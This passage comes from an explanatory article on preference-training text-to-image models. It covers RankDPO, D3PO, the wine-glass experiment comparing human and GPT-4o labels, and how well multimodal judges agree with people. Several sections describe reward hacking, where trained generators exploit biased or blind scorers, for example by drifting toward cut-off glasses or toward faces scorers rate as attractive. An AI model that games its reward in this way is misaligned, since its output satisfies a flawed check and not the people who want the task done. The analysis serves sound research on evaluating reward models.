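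SD3-Medium gained less on most tests. This isn't surprising, because it started out stronger, its makers had already trained it on human preferences, and many of Syn-Pic's images came from weaker generators. Its largest gains on GenEval were in counting, from 63% to 72%, and in giving two objects different colours, from 58% to 66%.

The VQAScore results are the least trustworthy, because VQAScore was also one of the models used to label the training data. DSG uses a different question-answering model, and GenEval relies mostly on an object detector, so both provide more independent evidence.

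In a user study on 450 DPG-Bench prompts, people judged overall quality, including how well the images matched the prompt. They chose RankDPO's images more often than those from plain SDXL or from Diffusion-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic. The study tested only SDXL, so the evidence for SD3-Medium comes entirely from automatic tests.

### New images, new labels or a new loss

RankDPO differs from Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic in its images, labels and loss, so Karthik and colleagues also trained SDXL in several other ways and tested each version on DPG-Bench. In this table, "Syn-Pic" means images from all four generators unless otherwise noted.

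| Training | Images | Labels | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| DPO | Pick-a-Pic v2 | Human | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
| DPO | Syn-Pic | Random | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| DPO | Syn-Pic | HPSv2.1 | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| DPO | Syn-Pic | Five models | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| DPO with gain weights | Syn-Pic | Five models | 79.15 | 87.43 | 0.82 |
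| RankDPO | Syn-Pic | Five models | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO | SDXL only | Five models | 78.40 | 86.76 | 0.74 |

Most of the 4.6-point gain in DSG comes from the labels. The new images with random labels add 1.0 point, replacing the random labels with the five models' votes adds 3.2, and the ranking loss adds 0.4. The loss contributes more on VQAScore, where it adds 1.25 points of the total 3.2-point gain, nearly all of it from the gain weights rather than the rank discount.

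It's odd that random labels produced a one-point gain, because updates from pairs with randomly chosen winners should roughly cancel out and leave the model where it started. The gain may therefore be mostly due to chance. If so, the 0.4 points from the ranking loss and the 0.8 points from using five scoring models instead of HPSv2.1 alone could easily be due to chance too. The 3.2-point gap between random and pooled labels is much less likely to be due to chance.

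The last row shows a test of whether SDXL was only learning to imitate better generators. Karthik and colleagues built a similar dataset from SDXL's own images, varying only the random seed. With this dataset, the model kept most of its gain in prompt-following but lost most of its gain in visual quality, which must therefore have come largely from the other generators' images. PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade are the most likely sources, since SD3-Medium's images score lower on Q-Align than SDXL's.

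Supervised fine-tuning on Syn-Pic's winning images alone reached a DSG of 76.56, well below the 78.84 of DPO with the same labels, so the losing images were useful. Fine-tuning still nearly matched Diffusion-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic's human pairs. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic's winners had made SDXL worse, which suggests that Syn-Pic's newer images matter.

Like the VisionPrefer study, this one did not compare human and automatic labels on the same images. Training on the human labels gave a score 2.1 points lower than training on the five models' votes, but the human labels belonged to older, lower-resolution images. Karthik and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality. The experiment does show that pooled scorer labels are far better than random ones, and that the newer images and their labels together beat Pick-a-Pic.

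### Pooling cancels some errors and keeps others

If five scorers each pick the better image 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote picks the better image 84% of the time, because three or more of them seldom go wrong on the same pair. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

Pooling can make labels worse when the scorers share a bias. If each scorer is wrong 70% of the time on some kinds of pair, the majority is wrong 84% of the time. The errors also become more consistent, and an image model can learn consistent errors more easily than random ones.

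Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, found errors of the kind that do cancel. They worked on inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. For each prompt, the model generated 16 candidates, and a scorer's highest and lowest choices became the training pair. HPSv2 favoured bright, busy pictures with vivid colours, while PickScore favoured dim, simple, muted ones. The researchers also pooled nine scorers by averaging their rankings, and had GPT-4 grade the results for two inpainting models on a benchmark called BrushBench:

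| Source of labels | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| Random | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Nine scorers pooled | 82.2 | 84.6 |

HPSv2 scores vivid pictures highly, so its labels improved FLUX.1 Fill, which made plainer pictures, but did little for BrushNet, whose pictures were already vivid. The pooled labels came a close second with both models, so a developer who doesn't know which scorer suits a model can pool the scorers' labels and lose very little. Random labels didn't help here, which is another reason to doubt the one-point gain in RankDPO's experiment.

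The same study found signs of shared errors. As Shen and colleagues added more HPSv2-labelled data, the trained models' scores kept rising on HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer, but GPT-4's grades eventually fell sharply. GPT-4 may be wrong, but the pattern is what one would expect if the four scorers shared some faults. In the follow-up *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), Yuan, Shen and colleagues concluded that their original pooled labels still allowed the model to exploit the scorers, and proposed a recalibrated version.

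One shared error begins with the human labels. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. This happened whether the instructions were to rank by image quality or by aesthetic preference, though the effect was weaker for quality.

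Mannering and colleagues then altered 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how the scores changed. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward the correlation was only 0.30, and it disappeared when each image had a detailed caption. They didn't test VQAScore. So at least three of Syn-Pic's five scoring models tend to give attractive faces higher scores, enough for a majority. Adding more scorers trained on similar human choices would probably not correct this.

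Whether this is an error depends on the prompt. A user who asks for a portrait may be happy with an attractive one. But steering with HPSv2.1 can also push images away from what the prompt asks for. When the researchers used it to steer the generator PixArt-α on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

ImageReward and HPS share some faults. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), both generally give their highest scores to images of White people, and steering a generator with either one turned images of varied people into images of White people. They also fail to penalise distorted shapes reliably. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested them on 202 pairs in which only one image had obvious faults such as duplicated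 limbs. HPS scored the sound image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing, and ImageReward did so in 68%. Janus-Pro, another type of image generator, still produced such faults after the researchers trained it using HPS and an object detector to score its images.

Research on language models has reached the same conclusion. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that pooled reward models were harder to exploit than single ones, and harder still when the members were pretrained separately. Some exploits survived because every member made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that enlarging a pool with a shared bias leads to the model that is best according to the biased average. Agreement between scorers also does not show that they are right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that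 disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between judges.

Removing an error that the models in a pool share requires information from outside the pool. Two studies did this, with remedies that work only for errors somebody has already noticed. Mannering and colleagues estimated each face's attractiveness separately and adjusted the scores to depend less on it. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. For damaged shapes, Hong, Kao and colleagues used about 200 example images to refine the instructions for a multimodal judge, Qwen2.5-VL, which then chose the undamaged image in 80% of the test pairs.

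## The wine-glass experiment: human annotators against GPT-4o

The VisionPrefer and Syn-Pic studies could not separate the effect of the labeller from that of the images. Pyatko (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, came closer. Pyatko trained Stable Diffusion twice to draw a completely full wine glass, once with people picking the better image of each pair and once with GPT-4o picking. The training method, prompt, written criteria and example pairs stayed the same. Pyatko works for Rapidata, which sells human labels and so had a commercial interest in the outcome.

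### D3PO: denoising as a series of decisions

Both runs used D3PO, the version of DPO that also trained the models in the VisionPrefer comparison. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, treat image generation as a series of decisions. At each step the situation consists of the prompt c, the time step t and the current noisy image x_t. The decision is which slightly cleaner image x_(t−1) comes next. The network calculates a centre μ_θ for that next image and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of size σ_t, so the probability of any particular decision is easy to compute:

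log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) = −‖x_(t−1) − μ_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

One DPO loss could cover the whole path, but training would then have to hold every step in memory at once. Yang, Tao and colleagues put this at about 6 GB per step and more than 100 GB in total. D3PO instead applies a separate DPO loss to each step:

L_t = −log σ( β [ r_w − r_l ] ), with r = log( p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) / p_ref(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) )

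Here r_w is the log ratio for the winner's step and r_l the one for the loser's.

For each prompt, the sampler makes two images from the same starting noise, adding different random noise at each later step, and saves the steps that produced each one. The labeller compares only the finished images. Training then goes through the saved steps, making those that led to the preferred image more probable and those that led to the other image less probable. With 20 sampling steps, one label provides 20 training examples.

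Suppose σ_t is 0.1 and the reference model puts the centre for some pixel at 0.50 on both paths. Random noise then moves the pixel to 0.60 in the winner and 0.45 in the loser. If training moves both centres to 0.52, the winner's log ratio is (0.10² − 0.08²) / 0.02 = 0.18 and the loser's is (0.05² − 0.07²) / 0.02 = −0.12. With β = 0.1, the value in the D3PO paper, this pixel adds 0.03 to the logit. D3PO thus moves the centre towards the values that random noise produced in the winning image.

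The derivation follows DPO's but replaces the reward with Q, the total reward expected after a given decision. The best model is p_ref × exp(Q/β), divided by a normalising constant that depends on the situation. The paper leaves this constant out. This doesn't affect the loss at the first step, because both paths start from the same noise and the constant cancels. From the second step on, the two noisy images differ, so their constants differ and the loss is only approximate.

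D3PO also applies the final label to every step. Yang, Tao and colleagues compare this to game-playing programs that reward every move of a won game. Some of the steps that produced a winning picture can still be bad. For example, a late step might smudge the stem of the glass in a picture with a good layout. Over many pairs, such errors should partly average out.

### Real paths and fresh pairs

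D3PO trains on the real paths, so it doesn't need the forward-noising approximation used in Diffusion-DPO (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2024). But it can't learn from collections of finished pictures such as Pick-a-Pic, so the current model has to make every pair, and somebody has to label the new pairs before training can continue.

The main advantage of this on-policy training is that the labels address faults the model has now. In the largest human test of D3PO, 16 people compared image pairs for 4,000 prompts in each of ten training rounds. Other raters then compared four versions of the model on 300 prompts. They chose D3PO's images 55.7% of the time, the untuned model's 14.7% and those of a model fine-tuned only on the preferred images 11%. The remaining choices went to images from a model trained with a loss weighted by a reward model's scores.

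The labels are hard to reuse, however. Thousands of choices between images of wine glasses are of little use to a developer who next wants to improve how the model draws hands. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that D3PO avoids the errors of a badly specified reward model, but that a reward model can generalise to new prompts and be used in several rounds of training.

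### One prompt and five criteria

Pyatko chose the wine glass because the photographs that image models learn from rarely show one filled to the brim. In July 2025, Flux and Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed when prompted for a full glass. The shortage also rules out supervised fine-tuning on good examples, but preference training needs only pairs in which one attempt is better than the other.

Both labellers received the same five criteria, in order of priority:

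1. There is exactly one glass.
2. The picture shows it from the side.
3. The glass has a proper stem, and its bowl is completely visible.
4. The glass is full.
5. The liquid is wine.

The better image is the one that meets the highest-ranked criterion on which the two differ. An image that meets the first three criteria beats one that meets the first, second, fourth and fifth, so a half-full glass inside the frame should beat a full one that the frame cuts off. Fullness ranks only fourth because the untuned model often produced deformed glasses that failed the earlier criteria.

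Training ran for 100 epochs on eight GPUs, each generating 16 pairs per epoch. This made 128 pairs per epoch and 12,800 in total. Rapidata collected two human responses per pair, about 25,600 in all. GPT-4o had to explain each choice briefly.

Seven example pairs showed how to apply the criteria. Human annotators had to do well enough on these pairs before labelling real ones. GPT-4o saw the examples in its prompt and labelled everything without having to pass a test. Screening annotators is good practice, but it gave the humans an advantage.

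The human annotators and GPT-4o judged the same images only at the start. As each model learned from its own labeller's choices, it produced different images for the next epoch. The experiment therefore compares two complete training processes and can't show how often people and GPT-4o agree on the same pairs.

### What people preferred

Pyatko compared the two models at several checkpoints by showing people one image from each. They picked the image they preferred and the one that had more glitches and looked more likely to be AI-generated. The model trained on human labels did better on both measures at every checkpoint. After epoch 80 its lead grew, and it won 60% to 70% of comparisons. Both models still depicted the prompt better than untuned Stable Diffusion.

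Each evaluation used 32 image pairs with eight responses per pair, and Pyatko averaged five evaluations. If each evaluation used new images, that makes 160 pairs per checkpoint. Even if all eight people always agreed about a pair, the standard error would be about four points, so the late lead is unlikely to be due to chance in who voted. But the published error range covers repeated evaluations, not repeated training. Each labeller had one main training run, so some of the gap could come from chance differences between the runs.

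The evaluation measured general appeal, not how often each model met the five criteria or how full the glasses were. One model was trained on human labels and the other on GPT-4o's. The criteria don't mention realism, yet the images from the model trained on human labels looked more natural. When two images met the same criteria, the human annotators probably chose the one they liked more, and the model learned that preference from their labels. This is a benefit of human labels for a developer who wants appealing pictures, but it makes the result weaker evidence about whether people or GPT-4o applied the written criteria better.

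The test used a single prompt, an old image model and one judge. Rapidata has since compared a multimodal model with people on 325 pairs of pet images, but that comparison comes from the same seller, and Rapidata did not train an image model on either set of labels.

### A bowl cut off by the frame

Late in training, the model that learned from GPT-4o's labels increasingly drew glasses whose bowls ran past the edge of the picture, which violates the third criterion.

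In one published pair, the frame cuts off the glass on the left. GPT-4o chose that image and explained that both pictures met the first three criteria and both glasses were full. Both statements were wrong. Pyatko found many similar mistakes, although one of the seven examples covered this exact point.

To test whether the long list of criteria had confused GPT-4o, Pyatko gave it a single image and asked only whether the bowl was entirely inside the frame. GPT-4o wrongly answered that it was. The error therefore came from GPT-4o's perception, and clearer criteria would probably not have fixed it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini-high, which reason at length before answering, got the same question right. This was only a spot check, and nobody in this experiment trained an image model on labels from o3 or o4-mini-high, but it suggests that the problem was specific to GPT-4o rather than common to multimodal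 judges in general.

GPT-4o's failure to notice the frame doesn't by itself explain why cut-off glasses became more common. If it had ignored the frame and chosen at random, cut-off glasses would have won about half of their comparisons with complete ones, and their share would have stayed roughly constant. Something else must have favoured them, though Pyatko doesn't say what. A close-up shows a bigger glass with more wine, which may look fuller. A labeller who notices that the glass is cut off rejects the image on the third criterion, but GPT-4o would often have passed it on the third and then preferred it on the fourth.

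On-policy training can turn a small bias of this kind into a large one. In an invented example, 5% of the model's glasses are cut off at first, and the judge picks the cut-off glass in 60% of pairs with one cut-off glass and one whole glass. Each new model then draws cut-off glasses as often as they appeared among the previous round's winners.

| Round | Share of glasses cut off | Mixed pairs out of 128 |
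|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 12 |
| 5 | 12% | 26 |
| 10 | 25% | 48 |
| 15 | 47% | 64 |
| 20 | 71% | 52 |

At the start, the bias can affect only 12 of 128 pairs, so a developer checking a sample of the labels might easily miss it. As cut-off glasses become more common, the judge can favour them in more pairs. In a fixed dataset, the number would stay at 12.

The same process works in reverse for a labeller who sees the fault. If that labeller always chose the complete glass, the share of cut-off glasses would fall from 5% to 0.25% in one round. If some other change later made cut-off glasses more common, they would appear more often in the next batch of pairs, and training on the new labels would reduce them again. On-policy training can therefore repair only the faults that its labeller notices.

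A fixed reference model would eventually limit such a drift. In their experiments with human feedback, Yang, Tao and colleagues replaced the reference with the newly trained model after every epoch, which removes that limit. Pyatko doesn't specify whether the wine-glass runs used a fixed or an updated reference.

### Without the criteria

Pyatko also ran the experiment without the criteria, asking only which image matched the prompt better. Both models collapsed, so human labels alone were not enough to prevent it. One likely reason is that many early pairs had no obvious winner. If one image shows a deformed glass full of wine and the other a well-shaped glass half full, two sensible people may disagree about which is better. The priority list settles such cases the same way every time.

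Another run used DDPO, an older method that trains on numerical rewards instead of pairs. It produced glasses filled to the brim, but the liquid looked more like beer than wine, so the model again got closer to one requirement by breaking another, as it had with the cut-off bowls.

### What each pair cost

Labelling the 12,800 pairs cost about $100 with human annotators and about $130 with GPT-4o. Each pair cost about 0.78 cents for two human responses and 1.02 cents for one GPT-4o judgement. A single human response cost about 0.39 cents, less than a tenth of the five cents assumed in the estimate for Pick-a-Pic.

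GPT-4o was the more expensive labeller mainly because of the examples. Every request included the 14 images from the seven example pairs and the two to be judged. OpenAI bills by the token, a small unit of text or image data. According to OpenAI's *Images and vision*, each image sent to GPT-4o uses 85 tokens plus 170 for each tile of 512 by 512 pixels. If each wine-glass picture filled one tile, the 16 images used 4,080 tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists $2.50 per million input tokens, so the images would cost 1.02 cents per pair, almost exactly what Pyatko paid. The match must be partly luck, since this estimate excludes the written instructions and answers. Without the examples, the images would have cost about 0.13 cents per pair, but Pyatko reports that the judge then became inconsistent and the model collapsed.

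The price of human labels has hardly changed. Rapidata's *Pricing* starts at $4 per 1,000 responses, so 25,600 responses would cost at least $102. GPT-4o's list price would still give a total of about $130, but OpenAI will withdraw the model from its developer service on January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Newer OpenAI models count image tokens differently. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* shows a rate of 1.2 tokens for each patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or about 307 for a 512-pixel square. If that rate applies to the models below, 16 images take about 4,900 tokens, and labelling the same number of pairs would cost roughly:

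| Labeller | Cost per pair | Cost of 12,800 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People, two responses | 0.80 cents | $102 |
| GPT-4o | 1.02 cents | $131 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 cents | $6 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.98 cents | $126 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.9 cents | $503 |

The figures for the four judges cover only image input, at OpenAI's standard rates and its price for Luna. Written explanations cost extra, especially if the model reasons at length. But the 14 example images are the same in every request, and OpenAI charges much less for repeated input. With that discount, the images would cost about $21 for Sol and $85 for Astra.

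In 2025, human labels cost slightly less than GPT-4o's. Luna could now label the pairs for about a sixteenth of the human price, but the saving is worthless if Luna has a blind spot like GPT-4o's, and checking for one requires some human labels. At its current list price, o3, which could see the edge of the frame, would cost about as much as GPT-4o: 0.72 cents per pair for the 16 images, plus 0.4 cents for 500 tokens of reasoning.

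Speed matters too, because on-policy training has to wait for each batch of labels. The wine-glass runs needed 256 human responses per epoch. Rapidata advertises up to 100,000 responses an hour. At that rate, a batch would take about nine seconds, and all the labels for the experiment would take about 15 minutes.

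## How often multimodal judges agree with people

The wine-glass experiment did not establish how often GPT-4o and people choose the same image. Other studies have measured agreement by giving judges and people the same pairs. Their rates range from 50% to 93%, and much of the variation comes from the choice of pairs. GPT-4 Vision matched human labels about 70% of the time in the VisionPrefer tests, the ViPO team reported 84% for images, and Qwen2.5-VL reached 83% and 93% in the work on Debiased DPO. On harder pairs, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, measured 50% and 59% for two Qwen2.5-VL models.

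### How far people agree with each other

Two annotators pick the same image in about 65% of ImageReward's pairs and 78% of HPD's. The gap seems to come mostly from the images. HPD v2's test set mixes nine generators of very uneven quality, and *Human Preference Score v2* reports agreement for each pairing. Annotators agreed on 93% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but on only 62% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2. Agreement averages 65% across the six pairings of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0, CogView2 and DALL·E 2, the same as for ImageReward's pairs.

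These rates also come from people who had been screened, and an unscreened group would probably agree less. The annotation company behind *ImageReward* tested candidates and rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators. HPD v2's team hired 61% of its candidates after a similar test, though someone with a low score could still get in by explaining their choices well.

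People who broadly agree about individual images can still disagree about which of two similar images is better, because a one-point difference in ratings is enough to reverse the order of the two. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three people rated each image on five-point scales. All three gave the same rating about a quarter of the time, and their ratings were within one point of each other about 85% of the time.

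Because people disagree with each other, there is a limit to how often any judge can agree with them. Suppose a share p of people prefer the more popular image in a pair. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a perfect judge, which always picks the more popular image, matches a random person's label with probability p. If p were the same for every pair, 65.3% agreement between people would mean the perfect judge scores about 78%. If people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would score only 65.3%. The true limit is between these two figures, and for HPD, where agreement is 78.1%, it is between 78% and 87%.

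HPSv3's 66.8% on ImageReward's pairs could therefore be close to the best possible score or 11 points below it. Finding out which would require several votes on each pair.

### A single person against the majority

When researchers do collect several votes, they usually treat the majority's choice as correct and compare the judge's score with an average person's. If every pair splits 78 to 22, the average person matches the majority 78% of the time. A judge that matches it 80% of the time scores higher than that person but still picks the less popular image in a fifth of the pairs. People disagree with the majority partly because of individual taste or carelessness, so their disagreements tend to cancel out as more people vote. But a judge tends to disagree with the majority repeatedly on the same kind of image, as GPT-4o did with the cut-off wine glasses, so collecting more labels from the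 same judge only repeats those disagreements.

The comparison is also misleading if a person's own vote counts towards the majority. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two groups of five professional designers compared posters, logos and other graphic designs from four recent generators. The designers split 3–2 on 46.6% of the pairs and 4–1 on 36.1%, and were unanimous on 17.3%, so two designers picked the same image only about 58% of the time.

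Zhu and colleagues put a single designer's agreement with the other four at 74.1%, but their formula counts the designer's own vote when determining the majority. On a 3–2 split, it credits the three designers in the majority with a match, even though the other four votes are tied 2–2 for each of them. For each designer in the minority, the other four votes are 3–1 against. If a tie counts as half a match, a single designer agrees with the other four only about 60% of the time.

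Six open multimodal judges matched the designers' majority on 51% to 54% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%, and HPSv2.1 did so on 54%. A small model trained on the designers' own choices reached 61%, which is roughly as close to the panel as a single designer gets after the correction, though far short of the uncorrected 74%. The judges without such training fall short of both the corrected and uncorrected figures.

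A fairer comparison sets each judge's agreement with a panel against that of a person held out of the panel. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* for judges of software text, such as summaries of code. The best judges from three earlier studies all scored below the held-out person overall. Some judges appeared to do better than people on the most disputed items, but for code summaries, a person put in the judge's place gained the same apparent advantage. Items count as disputed when their own raters disagree, and that disagreement lowers those raters' scores but not an outsider's.

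### Scores on recent benchmarks

For the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues had three professional annotators compare each pair of images from recent generators. To remove divided opinion, they dropped pairs that tied and pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference. Annotators agreed 95.3% of the time on the remaining 1,000 pairs, so nearly all of a judge's disagreements with them are the judge's errors.

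| Judge or scorer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.1% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% |

Judges have improved quickly. In this ranking, GPT-4o was 14 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, and ImageReward was barely better than guessing. Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, so today's best judges probably score higher.

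The scores would also be higher on ordinary pairs, because Hu and colleagues removed the easy ones. Before any person saw the images, nine multimodal judges assessed each pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs on which at least 90% of these verdicts agreed. This also removed pairs about which nearly all the judges made the same mistake, so the benchmark can't reveal errors that all nine share.

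Agreement was up to 12 points lower when both images came from the same generator. This matters for preference training because on-policy methods such as D3PO use only pairs of this kind. Agreement also varied with the source of the prompts. According to the supplement to the conference version, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), agreement ranged across judges from 47% to 66% for prompts from the WISE benchmark, the lowest of any source, and from 48% to 78.5% for prompts from RealUnify.

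*MJ-Bench* (2024) tests judges separately on match to the prompt, safety, image quality and bias, rather than on a single overall preference. The judges include both general multimodal models and scorers such as PickScore and HPSv2.1. The paper also fine-tunes SD1.5 on feedback from each of six judges and has people evaluate the resulting images. This tests a labeller more directly, since training may lead the model to make images quite unlike the pairs in a benchmark.

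A judge that ranks image models correctly can still be a poor source of preference labels. Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026), in *Autoregressive Mosaics*, had two small judges score about 12,900 tiny pictures that eight language models drew by writing code. The judges ranked the eight models in the same order, but their scores for individual pictures correlated only moderately, at 0.43 to 0.54. Averaging over many pictures hides errors in individual scores, which preference labels would pass on to the trained model.

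### Which qualities judges miss

For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated images on overall quality and six specific attributes: aesthetics, composition, style, artifacts such as unrendered patches, anatomy, and the presence of the requested objects. Several models then rated the same pairs.

The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o did best of the general models, but its kappa for overall quality was only 0.18, against 0.16 for PickScore. Its kappas for the other attributes ranged from 0.11 for style to 0.23 for the requested objects. On a subset of the pairs, the AI researchers and college students agreed with each other much more, with kappas of 0.34 to 0.70. Kappa is harsh because it counts "slightly better"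 and "significantly better" as different answers. Correlation, which gives credit for near misses, shows a similar gap, with 0.46 for GPT-4o's overall ratings and 0.75 to 0.88 between the two groups of people. The paper's conclusion that the models align well with people on overall quality therefore seems too generous.

The models also weighed the attributes differently from people. People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings correlated strongly with that attribute. Training on labels from such a judge would probably improve prompt-following more than appearance.

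The multimodal judges failed most clearly on anatomy. In a separate test, Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered a 3D human body in many poses, half of them with joints bent in impossible ways, and asked whether each body was anatomically correct. A human evaluator was right 78% of the time. GPT-4o scored 51.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 47.8%, all close to guessing. A model fine-tuned for the study reached only 57.6%. In a similar test of whether objects were placed in the right direction relative to each other, GPT-4o scored 75% and the human evaluator 99%.

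The models often misjudged energetic but possible poses, such as kicking a football, as impossible. Asking them to estimate the joint angles first didn't help. The estimates were reasonable, but the final answers were right only 46% to 54% of the time. An image model trained on such judgements would learn little about avoiding twisted limbs, and might learn to avoid lively poses instead. All the models in the study are old, and the rendered bodies don't look like most generated images, so the result may not hold for current judges.

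### Position bias

A judge has position bias if its choice depends on which image comes first. Zhu and colleagues measured this by showing the six judges every pair in both orders. The judges chose the same position both times, and therefore a different image each time, on 44% to 87% of pairs.

Zhu and colleagues counted each such pair as half right. Qwen3-VL-4B chose by position on 77.5% of pairs, which gave it 38.75 points out of 100. Its final score was 53.0, so it must have been right on about 63% of the remaining pairs. The same calculation for all three sizes of Qwen3-VL gives:

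| Judge | Pairs chosen by position | Implied accuracy on the rest | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5% | 63% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.9% | 62% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46.3% | 57% | 53.6% |

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between position bias and perception. A simpler explanation is that the smallest model avoided position bias only when the difference between the images was obvious. The largest model gave consistent answers on many more pairs, including harder ones, which it got wrong more often.

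If a developer queries the judge once per pair and shuffles the images, position bias mostly adds random errors. It does more harm if the order follows a pattern, such as the newer model's image always coming first. Querying in both orders and discarding inconsistent answers removes the problem, but it doubles the number of queries and, with Qwen3-VL-4B, would leave fewer than a quarter of the pairs. It also misses cases where the judge picks the wrong image in both orders.

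Reversing the order is only one of several checks. *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark on the outputs of computer vision methods, controls for order and also tests judges with the image removed or altered. A judge that still gives the expected answer without the image can't have based it on what the image shows. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests whether a judge compares the question, the image and the response with one another. Studies of text-only judges could not detect a failure to do this.

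### Pairs that people call a tie

Forced choices cause a different kind of error. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied the cultural values that generated images convey, such as individualism or respect for authority. In one test, three people and three multimodal judges compared 60 pairs of images and said which image in each pair expressed a given value more strongly, or whether the two were about the same. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its answer counted only if it was the same both times.

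| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 54% | 0.30 |
| Between two judges | 74% | 0.55 |
| Judges' majority with people's majority | 38% | 0.15 |

Most of the disagreement was over ties. By majority vote, the people rated the two images about the same in 30 of the 60 pairs, but the judges did so in only 5. The published rates imply that the judges and the people agreed on almost none of the ties. In the other 30 pairs, where the people's majority chose an image, the judges' majority chose the same one 22 times.

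The question was about values, and ties may be less common when people judge image quality. In Pick-a-Pic, ties make up only about 12% of pairs. But if a developer asks a judge to name a winner for every pair, Diffusion-DPO treats a near-tie the same as a clear preference. Random choices on such pairs would largely cancel out in training. The judges' 74% agreement suggests that their choices were far from random, so a model trained on them could learn a preference that people don't have.

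The judges agreed with people much more closely on a simpler question. Lyu and colleagues had three models look for visible evidence of each value in 60 single images and check one another's findings. The models' combined verdict on whether the evidence supported the value matched the human majority 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. The simpler question may explain only part of the improvement, because the procedure was also far more elaborate than a single comparison.

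### Voting among judges

Judges can agree with each other often and still be inaccurate. In the test of values, the best single judge, a Gemini model, matched the people's majority on 50% of pairs, and the other two each matched it on 37%. The three judges' majority vote matched it on 38%, so adding two judges to the Gemini model made the labels worse. A vote can cancel only the errors that the judges don't share, as with the pooled scorers in Syn-Pic.

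*LLMAdBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in judgements of advertising in chatbot answers. Five of the eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed more with one another than with the other three, although the five came from different companies. Using judges from different companies therefore does not guarantee independent opinions. The majority vote of all eight was also less accurate than a small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on human preferences. The test used only text, but the small model trained on designers' choices in TASTE also did better than much larger general judges.

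### Labels for divided opinion

A label that names only a winner can't distinguish a 5–0 vote from a 3–2 vote. A soft label records the share q of people who preferred the first image. With z for the logit in the DPO loss, the loss becomes

L = −q log σ(z) − (1 − q) log σ(−z)

The gradient of the soft-label loss with respect to the logit z is σ(z) − q, where q is the share of votes for the preferred image, so it reaches zero when the model's estimate σ(z) equals q. An ordinary label sets q to 1, which σ(z) cannot reach at any finite logit. For a 3–2 vote, q is 0.6 and the target logit is about 0.41. If the logit is already 1.5, where σ(z) is 0.82, an ordinary label still raises it, with a weight of 0.18, while the soft label lowers it, with a weight of 0.22. For an even split, the target logit is 0, so the pair trains the model to favour neither image.

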